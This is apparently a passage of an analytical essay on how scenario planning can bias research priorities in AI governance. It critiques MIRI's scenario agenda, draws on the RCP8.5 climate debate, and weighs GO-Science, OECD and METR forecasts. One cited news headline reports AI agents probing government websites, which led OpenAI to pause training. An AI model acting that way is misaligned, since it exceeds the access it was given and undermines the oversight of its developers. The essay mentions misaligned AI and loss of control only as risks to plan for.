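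Some scholars object that experiments remove the complexity that scenario planning is meant to address. Derbyshire and colleagues answer that medical researchers test individual treatments even when an illness has many causes, and then test the treatments together. They want experiments to test whether an exercise has an effect and case studies to explain how. This combination seems right, especially for long workshops, where a discussion, a vote or one persuasive participant could have caused the result.

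### A trial for research priorities

None of these studies tested whether scenarios lead to better research priorities. Phadnis and colleagues came closest, but they didn't measure whether the investments their experts favoured turned out to be useful. A trial could measure this for research questions at fairly low cost.

1. **Recruit the teams.** The organisers recruit 120 governance researchers and put them into 40 teams of three. They then assign 20 teams at random to use scenarios. They randomise whole teams because people in a discussion influence one another.
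2. **Give everyone the same material.** All the teams receive the same 40 research questions and the same briefing on AI, and have two days to work. One group uses a set of four scenarios, while the other discusses the questions in any way it likes except with scenarios. Equal time matters because two days of careful thought might improve a ranking by themselves.
3. **Record the rankings.** Each team divides 100 points among the questions. The organisers keep the results secret, so that they don't influence what other researchers work on.
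4. **Score the questions later.** After three years and again after six, a panel that hasn't seen the rankings interviews officials and reads laws, treaties and company policies. It gives each question from 0 to 3 points for how much an answer contributed to a real decision. A team's score is the average for the 40 questions, weighted by how it divided its 100 points.

The briefing needs particular care. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which a slanted account of the business environment greatly changed the scenarios people developed. If only one group's material described a recent AI accident, for example, the trial might measure the effect of reading about the accident rather than the effect of the scenarios.

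The workshops would take 240 working days in total, about a year of one person's time. But a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation as reliably, the organisers would need about 63 teams in each group, or nearly 380 people. They could probably find that many only by including graduate students or researchers from neighbouring fields.

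Counting only the answers that people used would also undervalue good questions that nobody researched. The panel should therefore keep a separate score for decisions that went badly, or that officials delayed, because an answer was missing. This score would require more judgement, since officials may not know what they could have learned from research.

A harder problem is that only one future will happen. In the invented example, the emergency plan is worth more than evaluator access on average, but it does better only in the take-off scenario, which has a 20% weight. If that weight is an accurate probability, there is an 80% chance that the team that made the better choice will look worse. Adding more teams wouldn't help, because they would all face the same future.

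The organisers could reduce this problem by repeating the trial in other fields, such as pandemic preparedness, energy and cybersecurity. If ten fields had the same odds and values as the example, and their futures were independent, the better choice would have the higher total about 69% of the time, compared with 20% for a single field. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because one war or recession could affect several fields.

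The organisers could learn something as soon as the workshops ended, without waiting six years. They could check whether the teams with scenarios had ranked the questions differently from the teams without them. They could also ask every team for the probability of each scenario, before and after the exercise, to see whether the totals rose above 100%. If the rankings were almost the same in both groups, teams like these could probably skip the scenarios and spend the two days on research.

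## How the choice of scenarios can bias an agenda

A scenario exercise can make a team's ranking of research priorities worse. If the people who write the scenarios leave out an important future, or describe one in a way that favours the policy they already want, careful scoring afterwards won't correct the mistake.

### Strategies presented as scenarios

A scenario describes circumstances a decision-maker has to cope with, while a strategy is something she can choose. MIRI's four scenarios are closer to strategies. Barnett and Scher favour one of them, the halt, and give it the most attention. They also rate the risks of all four themselves.

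Comparing a successful policy with an attempted one can bias the ratings. Off Switch and Halt is rated "low" for loss of control, misuse and war, but it assumes that countries have already agreed to a halt and are keeping to it. US National Project describes an attempt, and Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure for it, including war and an authoritarian power grab. They give no such list for the halt, although they call it difficult to implement. A fairer comparison would rate an attempt at a halt, including the chance that talks collapse or a country cheats. The halt might still rate best, but its ratings would probably be worse.

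The four scenarios also share assumptions about things no government can choose, such as how hard it is to align AI with human intentions. A national project would be much less dangerous if alignment were easy, but the ratings don't show this because they are based on the assumption that it is hard.

Barnett and Scher do say openly which scenario they favour and that the ratings are their own. An appendix lists the main points on which readers may disagree with them, including whether a halt is politically feasible, and they accept that being wrong on these would affect their plans. They also include many questions about the paths they reject. About 30 other people gave them comments or advice. An agenda from a group with a known position doesn't have to be neutral, but a team that borrows its scenarios should know that they reflect that position.

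GO-Science avoids part of the problem by leaving new British policy out of its scenarios. It includes decisions made in Washington and Beijing because British officials have to cope with those. Whether an event belongs in a scenario therefore depends on who will use the scenario. The White House can decide whether the United States races to superintelligence, while a British official or a small research group has to plan around that decision. MIRI's set therefore suits independent researchers better than it suits the American national security officials whom the agenda is also meant to help.

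Because of the British rule, GO-Science's scenarios can't show the government intervening in response to public distrust of AI. Yet GO-Science says that public trust could strongly affect how widely people use AI, particularly if distrust led to such intervention.

A team can test how much an agenda depends on one belief by reversing the belief and marking the questions again. Suppose alignment proves easier than Barnett and Scher think, and careful developers can reliably make AI pursue the goals they intend. People could still misuse AI, fight over it or use it to seize power. The table gives rough judgements of how the 18 main starred questions would fare in this case.

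| Effect of easier alignment | Questions |
|---|---|
| Keep most of their value, or gain some (9) | Computing power needed for frontier AI; emergency plans; algorithmic secrets; what future models can do; cost of running AI; size of the US lead; bringing other projects into a national one; racing between nations; decisive strategic advantage |
| Keep some of their value (6) | Control through chips; design of an off switch; support for an off switch; monitoring known computing power; other means of control; racing between companies |
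| Lose most of their value (3) | Which safety research to hand to AI first; safety plans; how a national project would notice that its strategy is too dangerous |

The off switch keeps some value because, as Barnett and Scher point out, the same monitoring and enforcement could help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They assume that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because a misaligned system would cause extinction whichever country built it. If the builder could control the system, who built it would matter a great deal, so the size of the American lead would matter more.

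Half of the 18 starred questions would still be important if alignment turned out to be easier, which is a good result for an agenda that assumes it is hard. It is more worrying that none of the 18 is mainly about stopping a small group from using obedient AI to take power. The full agenda includes a question about how to prevent power grabs by AI companies, but it isn't starred, and easier alignment would probably make it one of the top priorities.

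One remedy is to keep conditions and strategies in separate lists and score each question in every combination. Two levels of alignment difficulty and four strategies make eight combinations, so 18 questions would need 144 judgements instead of 72. Another is to use outside drafters. A supporter of a national project could write that scenario and rate its risks, and a supporter of light regulation could do the same for the light regulation scenario. These drafters would also be biased, so the team should publish their ratings next to its own.

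### Futures that are missing

MIRI's set has no scenario for slow technical progress, for a Chinese lead, or for a joint international project that starts without a halt. All three appear in the agenda, but only as ways another scenario could fail or as things to consider later.

| Missing future | Where it appears in the agenda | A question it would raise |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress is slow | A reason the US National Project might fail | What should governments monitor if the next breakthrough needs few chips? |
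| China leads | Another reason the US National Project might fail | What would persuade China to stop while it is ahead? |
| Countries build advanced AI together from the start | An option during a long halt, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN | How could partners stop one member from taking the results and leaving? |

Slow progress could change what research a halt would need. In the Slow Burn scenario, GO-Science warns that a lull might leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough, possibly from a new design that depends less on scale. Inspectors who watched only large clusters of chips could miss such a breakthrough. Barnett and Scher already ask how governments could control AI by means other than chips and security, and that question would be more urgent in this scenario.

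Barnett and Scher consider a plan in which the United States pauses at home first and then uses its lead to negotiate an international halt. That sequence would not work if China were ahead, because an American pause would gain no time. A Chinese lead is easier to imagine in Slow Burn, where companies compete on price, which favours China because of its energy supply and factories.

The agenda comes closest to joint development in one possible ending to Light-Touch, in which the United States and China monitor each other while slowly making their AI more capable. But each country keeps its own projects, so they don't have to decide who controls a shared model, as they would before starting a joint project. Barnett and Scher leave most such questions until after a halt has begun.

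They have a reason to keep the set small, and say they wouldn't focus on a scenario they thought very unlikely. This may justify leaving out the joint project. It is a weaker justification for leaving out slow progress and a Chinese lead, which they considered likely enough to list among the failures of a national project.

A published list of assumptions makes missing futures easier to find. The team can reverse each assumption and check whether any scenario covers the result. For example, Barnett and Scher assume that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and that China will respond to American AI development. Reversing these gives a future with decades of roughly human-level AI and another with no real race. The team can then write a page on each missing future and keep those that would add a new question to its top ten.

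A team can also borrow scenarios from another set, although that set will have its own gaps. GO-Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used. It says that very capable AI could instead be little used if access is restricted or if laws and organisations hinder its adoption, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. A team that studies work should probably write that low-use scenario itself.

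Reviewers can help find such gaps. GO-Science separated job losses from adoption in its 2026 set after peer reviewers commented on the earlier version. This shows that review can change how a set is built, but not that the new set leads to better priorities.

### Broad questions that look robust

A question can look useful in every scenario because it is vague. Barnett and Scher phrase two of the 18 questions in MIRI's table as topics, including "Understanding and forecasting model capabilities", which they mark as medium helpful in all four scenarios. Someone would want to understand what AI can do in almost any future.

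The topic includes at least eight separate lines of work. The table covers five of them and gives rough judgements of who would use the results of each and in which scenarios those results would matter most.

| Part of the topic | Who would use the answer | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| How much better does a model get with more computing power while it runs? | Inspectors deciding whether to watch the chips that run models as well as those that train them | Off Switch and Halt, Threat of Sabotage |
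| Which early signs come before a dangerous ability? | Regulators deciding whether a company may release a model openly | Light-Touch |
| How much would automated AI research speed up progress? | Leaders judging how quickly a small lead could become decisive | US National Project, Threat of Sabotage |
| Why are models so much better at some tasks than at others? | Officials deciding which AI systems people can safely use during a halt | Off Switch and Halt |
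| How do test scores rise with computing power? | Anyone who has to set a deadline | All four |

Only the last part looks robust. If a team chose the whole topic because it had four marks, and then spent a year on early signs of dangerous abilities, its work would mainly help in one scenario.

Scoring a broad topic as a whole can greatly overstate its value. Suppose a topic has four parts, each worth 8 in a different scenario and nothing in the other three. Someone scoring the whole topic will probably think of the useful part in each scenario and give the topic 8 in all four. But if the team has time for only one part and the scenarios have equal weights, its work is worth $8 / 4 = 2$ on average. A narrower question worth 6 in two of the scenarios and nothing in the other two averages 3, so the team should choose it, even though it looks less robust.

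Barnett and Scher acknowledge that many of their questions are still one or two steps away from being well-defined projects. That is reasonable for a list meant to give other researchers ideas, but it makes a count of marks less meaningful, because the count favours broader questions.

To test a question, the team can write a half-page summary of the finished report, with made-up results, and ask who would read it in each scenario. If the team has to keep changing the summary to suit the reader, the question is really several questions. The team should then split it before scoring and give marks only to pieces of work it could finish. But very narrow wording can make a question look contingent, so each question should usually be the size of one project.

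### When an extreme scenario becomes the baseline

Climate researchers have argued for years about RCP8.5, the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gases. In this scenario, the atmosphere traps about 8.5 more watts of heat per square metre by 2100 than it did before industrialisation. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reports that researchers had criticised its assumptions about future emissions, especially a dramatic expansion in coal use.

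Modellers developed RCP8.5 as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writers widely described it as "business as usual", according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre. Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, a University of Hamburg blog post, calls it arguably the most popular climate scenario and says that people often present it as the path the world is on without climate policies. The phrase "business as usual" makes it easy to confuse a scenario that assumes no new climate policy with a forecast of what would probably happen without one. The two can differ because coal could lose out to cheaper sources of energy even without new policy.

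It is hard to say exactly how much research used RCP8.5. Hausfather wrote in 2019 that a sizeable portion of recent climate impact studies had focused on it. HotAir's *The Great Climate Science Swindle Goes On* (2025), a polemical article on a partisan site, repeats the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.'s Google Scholar counts of 17,000 articles from 2018 to 2021 and 16,900 from 2022 to 2025. Because the HotAir article came out in June 2025, the second count covers less than three and a half years, so yearly use may have risen. The counts probably also include papers that criticise the scenario or use it only as an upper limit.

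In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. The climate scientist Michael Mann published a rebuttal the same day. According to Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, an earlier essay by Hausfather had argued that business as usual would probably lead to only about 3°C of warming, when people typically cited 3–5°C.

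The choice of baseline determines how valuable a policy appears. A policy that would hold warming to 2°C prevents 3°C of warming against a 5°C baseline, but only 1°C against a 3°C baseline. Similarly, a research question about preventing a disaster looks more important if everyone assumes the disaster is coming.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5, arguing that it tracked the world's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Critics answered that, using the same approach, two lower scenarios from a newer set matched near-term emissions much better than that set's equivalent of RCP8.5. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) maintained that the scenario was "neither problematic nor misleading". Even a close match so far would be weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways differ most in later decades.

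Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive. This seems right if researchers use RCP8.5 only as a stress test. An engineer designing a sea wall may want to know what happens in a very bad case, and warming could be severe even with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected. But the phrase matters when a government uses the scenario to estimate what its policies will achieve.

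Criticism was slow to have an effect. A 2017 paper by Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5 was exceptionally unlikely and shouldn't be a research priority. According to *the battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, a critical account from the American think tank AEI, other researchers cited the paper only 30 times in its first three years. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, compare such problems to a case in cancer research. Almost 900 publications about a supposed line of breast cancer cells had used skin cancer cells, and nearly 250 came out after scientists had conclusively identified the mistake. Pielke now writes that the extreme climate scenarios have been retired, almost a decade after he and his colleagues began calling for it.

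Something similar could happen in AI governance. Barnett and Scher write that the "default trajectory" of AI development has a high likelihood of ending in catastrophe. They may be right, but others could repeat "default" without their argument, and readers might not know whether it means the most likely future or the future without new policies. In the invented example with three questions, a team that treated take-off as its baseline would choose the emergency plan, however unlikely take-off was.

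A team can check its documents for terms such as "default", "baseline" and "on current trends". It should replace each one with a probability or with the condition it has in mind, such as "if governments pass no new laws". It should also check whether each main conclusion holds in a less extreme scenario, and publish both results.

Hostile review can also help. The team pays someone who disagrees with it to argue that its main scenario is implausible, and agrees in advance to publish the criticism with a reply. The reply matters because the 2017 paper shows that a field can overlook a published objection when nobody has to answer it.

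### Ranking again with one scenario removed

The removal test shows how far a ranking depends on any one scenario. For each scenario, the team removes only that one, scales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1, and ranks the questions again. The table shows the results for the invented example, in which the slow, continued and take-off scenarios have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Question | All three scenarios | Without slow | Without continued | Without take-off |
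|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty verification | 1.68 | 1.97 | 0.96 | 1.88 |
| Evaluator access | 2.09 | 2.13 | 1.68 | 2.31 |
| Emergency plan | 2.38 | 3.14 | 2.36 | 1.73 |

The emergency plan ranks first if either the slow or the continued scenario is removed, but last if take-off is removed. The plan may still be a good choice, but before committing to it, the team should examine take-off more closely than the other two scenarios and have its most hostile reviewer assess the take-off scenario.

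The same test can show whether the halt that Barnett and Scher favour determines their top questions. Suppose "very helpful" counts for two points and "medium helpful" for one, and the scenarios have equal weights. Emergency plans and algorithmic secrets tie for first with seven points each, and the computing power needed for frontier AI comes third with six. Without the halt, emergency plans and algorithmic secrets still lead with five points each, and computing power ties for third with four points. All three questions stay in the top three, counting ties, whichever scenario the team removes. Without the halt, the design of an off switch drops from three points to one and ties for last place.

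A team that doubts a halt will happen can still take its first few questions from this agenda. The test is rather lenient, though, because Barnett and Scher chose the 18 questions from about 400 with the halt in mind, and removing a column from the table doesn't restore the questions they left out.

Removing one scenario can also fail to reveal that a priority depends on it if a similar scenario remains. If a team that studies work removes Take-Off from the 2026 British set, Transformation Economy will still keep questions about mass unemployment near the top, so the team should remove both together. It can also add a scenario that the set lacks, such as one in which China leads, and check whether its first choice changes.

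## When scenarios go out of date

Scenarios about AI can age quickly. GO-Science warned that parts of its 2023 set might soon be dated. It didn't publish the set until April 2025, and it released a replacement in June 2026.

### What changed in the UK set

An annex to the 2026 report pairs each new scenario with its closest predecessor and lists six scores that changed. Five of the six match the scores in the new narratives.

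| New scenario | Uncertainty | Old score | New score in the annex | New score in the narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Access | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Slow Burn | Adoption | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | Capability | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Transformation Economy | Adoption | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Take-Off | Security | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Global cooperation | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Slow Burn's access score is 3 in the narrative but 2 in the annex. The 3 looks right, because in that scenario AI is cheap and open-weight models have closed part of the gap with the best systems. In Take-Off, which scores 2, the public waits about six months for the leading models. Copying the annex into a spreadsheet would make the two scenarios look equally closed.

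In less than three years, GO-Science revised "AI Disappoints", the scenario at the bottom of its 2023 range, into "Slow Burn" because it no longer thinks AI is likely to disappoint conclusively. Even if capabilities rose slowly, companies could find new uses for the systems they have.

The scales changed too, so scores from the two sets aren't comparable. Open Frontier scores two points lower on capability than its predecessor, "AI Wild West", but its AI is far more capable. In Wild West, the AI of 2030 makes convincing long videos, clones voices and writes text that nobody can identify as machine-made. In Open Frontier, it writes nearly all code and can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. GO-Science lowered the score to show that progress had slowed compared with what people now expect. A team can avoid having to redo its importance scores after a change like this by tying them to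 a specific ability, such as "AI can run a week-long hacking campaign", rather than to "capability 3".

Other changes didn't depend on later events, and a critical reader could have suggested them before the first set came out. Transformation Economy's adoption score rose because AI can't replace workers across the economy unless most firms use it, which was equally true in 2023. Take-Off's predecessor scored 4 out of 5 for safety even though its story included AI that might not do what people want. GO-Science added Augmented Growth partly to balance risks with opportunities, after deliberately leaving out favourable futures the first time.

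Merging two of the old scenarios into Take-Off removed a near-duplicate, but also the only future in which anyone could download highly capable models. In the new set, the one scenario with very open access has the lowest capability score. A team that studies open-weight models should probably write the missing scenario itself.

### Turning points that were due in 2025

The 2023 narratives included lists of "key turning points in 2025", which readers can now check. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a worldwide shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems that need less computing power. That shift didn't happen. GO-Science itself reports that since 2023, general-purpose systems have become more autonomous and the largest technology firms have more than doubled their capital spending.

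Wild West was more accurate about one of its turning points, in which authoritarian states start selling capable, competitively priced AI around the world. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and China has since taken the lead in open-weight systems.

A correctly predicted turning point is only weak evidence for the rest of its scenario. Cheap Chinese models, for example, would fit several futures. Dated turning points at least let readers notice when a scenario has gone wrong, but the 2026 narratives include no lists of them.

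### The OECD's lowest scenario

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025. For each OECD scenario, they estimated the longest software task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030, measuring length by the time a human expert would need.

| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Task length doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
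| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Task length doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The units are easy to misread because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so their days have 24 working hours. Their 24 days is therefore 576 hours, or about 14 forty-hour weeks, much longer than the month-long professional tasks in their description of the same scenario.

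The figure for stalled progress was already out of date when the OECD published it in February 2026. GO-Science cites a METR measurement from that month of a 12-hour time horizon at a success rate of about 50%, three times the OECD's figure for 2030. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

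The OECD paper is also inconsistent about where its projections start. The text says that GPT-5 could do tasks of 217 minutes, but a table gives the longest observed task as 137 minutes. The February measurement is well above double either figure (about 7 hours and 4.6 hours). It is also ahead of the "continues" path, which would reach 12 hours in August 2026 if it started from 217 minutes in August 2025, or in early 2027 if it started from 137 minutes in October 2025.

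METR's results don't show that progress is accelerating in the OECD's sense, because that scenario also requires AI that keeps learning on the job and sets its own strategy, which METR's test doesn't measure. GO-Science points out that the test covers specific tasks at partial reliability, so the results don't imply the same autonomy in messier work. GPT-5's 217 minutes at a 50% success rate falls to 26 minutes at 80%, so anyone who compares figures at different success rates could see a stall or a leap that isn't there.

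The "Progress stalls" scenario, at least as written, no longer describes a possible 2030 for software, because a return to the 2025 level would require AI to get worse or governments to withdraw the newer models. The scenario may still fit robotics, where the OECD's figure is only three minutes.

AI progress could still stall now. Applying the OECD's rule to the 12-hour measurement would put the plateau at about 24 hours. GO-Science's set doesn't cover this future either, because AI keeps improving in all five scenarios. A team that takes a plateau seriously should therefore write a new version of the scenario that starts from current systems. The research priorities would change too, because a plateau at today's level would leave AI much more useful to hackers than a plateau at the 2025 level.

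### MIRI's scenarios and the events of 2026

Barnett and Scher's scenarios are mainly about what governments do, so political news tests them better than benchmarks do. Four developments in 2026 seem relevant.

- OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.
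- Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.
- New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq (April 2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.
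- The United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue, which Axios (September 2026) covered in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

| Event | Closest scenario | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | Light-Touch | A company stopped because of danger, as governments would in a halt |
| White House accord | Light-Touch | The president took part, and outside auditors could later help to enforce limits |
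| RAISE Act | Light-Touch | The rules are binding, though they come from one state |
| US–China dialogue | Off Switch and Halt, or Threat of Sabotage | Neither country has agreed to limit its AI |

The year still looks mostly like Light-Touch, with some elements of other scenarios. OpenAI's pause resembles a halt, but as in Light-Touch, the company chose when to stop and will choose when to restart, and nothing obliges its rivals to pause too. Researchers now have a real case for studying Barnett and Scher's starred question about how to reduce racing between companies. They could begin by asking whether competitors used the pause to catch up.

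The dialogue is the hardest event to classify. Two governments moving towards a halt would want a way to discuss incidents, but so would two governments that threaten each other's data centres and want to avoid an accidental war. The dialogue is therefore weak evidence for which scenario is more likely. Talks about how to inspect each other's chips would be much stronger evidence of a move towards a halt, because countries that rely on sabotage have less use for such talks.

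None of the four events fits the US National Project well. This isn't much evidence against that scenario, because a government could take control of AI development quickly after a crisis.

### Signposts and triggers

A team that hasn't chosen signposts in advance can read almost any news as support for the scenario it already favours. GO-Science tells policymakers to ask what they would need to measure to know which future is coming, but its scenarios give them little to watch before 2028. Progress slows after 2028 in the two slow scenarios, and the sudden changes in Transformation Economy and Take-Off start in 2029.

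Teams can look for differences between scenarios that appear earlier. In Transformation Economy, open-weight models are about 18 months behind the best systems, while in Open Frontier the gap has narrowed significantly. A team could measure that lag every few months, starting now.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of developments that should prompt planners to revisit any scenario that assumes a long timeline: AI completing multiweek software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

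The first trigger may be close. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is 2.7 doublings from METR's figure of 12 hours. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 80 hours around September 2027. Between GPT-5's release and February 2026, the doubling time was closer to three and a half months, and at that rate AI would reach 80 hours around the end of 2026. But measurements from METR's current tasks become unreliable at 16 hours, so AI could reach the trigger without this showing in the measurement that most people watch. A team that adopts this trigger needs another test, such as giving an AI system ten real projects that each took a programmer at least two weeks. The team should decide beforehand how many projects the system has to finish.

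The second trigger is harder to observe from outside. AI companies can best track how much of their research AI does, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to share the figures because of competition and possible regulation. "Half of AI research" could also mean half the hours, half the experiments or half the code. Code would probably reach half first, so a team that hasn't chosen a definition may disagree about whether the trigger has been met.

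Different decisions also need different triggers. The RAND report ties safety and security measures to capabilities AI has demonstrated, while policies for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs. A research team usually has to start before either trigger, because its results need to be ready when officials act.

### A worked revision

With the more cautious weights in the invented example (50% for the slow scenario, 40% for continued progress and 10% for take-off), evaluator access is worth 2.12 and the emergency plan 1.76, so the team starts on evaluator access. It picks the multiweek software trigger as its signpost and estimates how likely the trigger is to fire within a year in each scenario. If the weights are probabilities, the team can use Bayes' rule to update them when the trigger fires. It multiplies each weight by the chance of the trigger firing in that scenario, then scales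 the results to add up to 100%.

| | Slow | Continued | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that the signpost fires within a year | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Weight if it fires | 17% | 55% | 28% |
| Weight if it doesn't | 63% | 34% | 3% |

If the signpost appears, the emergency plan rises to 2.81 and evaluator access falls to 2.06, so the emergency plan takes the lead. If it doesn't appear, evaluator access extends its lead, 2.15 to 1.33. Teams can easily forget that the absence of a signal is also evidence.

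The weights change more when the chances in the second row differ more. A signpost with a 40% chance of firing in every scenario would leave the weights unchanged, however dramatic the news.

The team also has a year less than when it set its scores. Suppose that in the take-off scenario, tractability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 for the plan and from 0.3 to 0.2 for evaluator access. The plan still comes first, but only by 2.26 to 1.94. If a team updates its weights but not its tractability scores, it will overrate urgent work that it no longer has time to finish.

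### Unfinished research

Suppose the team is four months from finishing its work on evaluator access when the signpost fires, and the plan would take a year. The team has three options. The values below assume that waiting four months lowers the plan's tractability in take-off to 0.2, and that finishing the evaluator access work a year late makes it useless in take-off but doesn't affect its value in the other scenarios.

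| Option | Value of evaluator access | Value of the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish evaluator access, then write the plan | 1.94 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| Write the plan, then return to evaluator access | 1.72 | 2.26 | 3.98 |
| Write the plan and abandon evaluator access | 0 | 2.26 | 2.26 |

The first two options are almost equal, but the practical effects of an interruption would probably make finishing the better choice. Researchers forget details, colleagues leave, and contacts at AI companies move on. Abandoning the work is much worse than either option, even though the plan now ranks first. A team can use the ranking to decide what to start next, which may differ from what it should be doing this month.

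How often a team should revise its scenarios depends partly on how noisy the evidence is. Hobbs and colleagues calculate that their fastest scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling in task length were 30% quicker than the last, but in 2034 if it were only 3% quicker. A few new measurements could easily move an estimate between those rates, and a team that rebuilt its research agenda each time would finish very little.

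Waiting too long is also risky. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend combining several imperfect indicators closer to real time. They also say it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true for a government building general expertise, but three years can determine whether a small team finishes a project in time for it to be useful.

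How much work a revision takes depends on what the team changes. Changing the weights takes minutes if the team has kept its scores in a spreadsheet. Rescoring the 20 top-ranked questions in five scenarios takes 100 judgements, perhaps an afternoon's work. Writing new scenarios takes far more work. GO-Science lists 13 departments and other government bodies that took part in its 2026 workshops, and 16 outside experts who reviewed or advised on the work.

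The team could reasonably check the signposts and update the weights every three months, and rescore the leading questions every six months or whenever a deadline moves. It should rewrite a scenario when events have made it impossible, as happened to the OECD's stall scenario, or when something important happens that fits none of the scenarios. Between these reviews, the team can respond to a new ranking by changing what the next available researcher works on, and interrupt a project only if its answer would no longer affect any decision.
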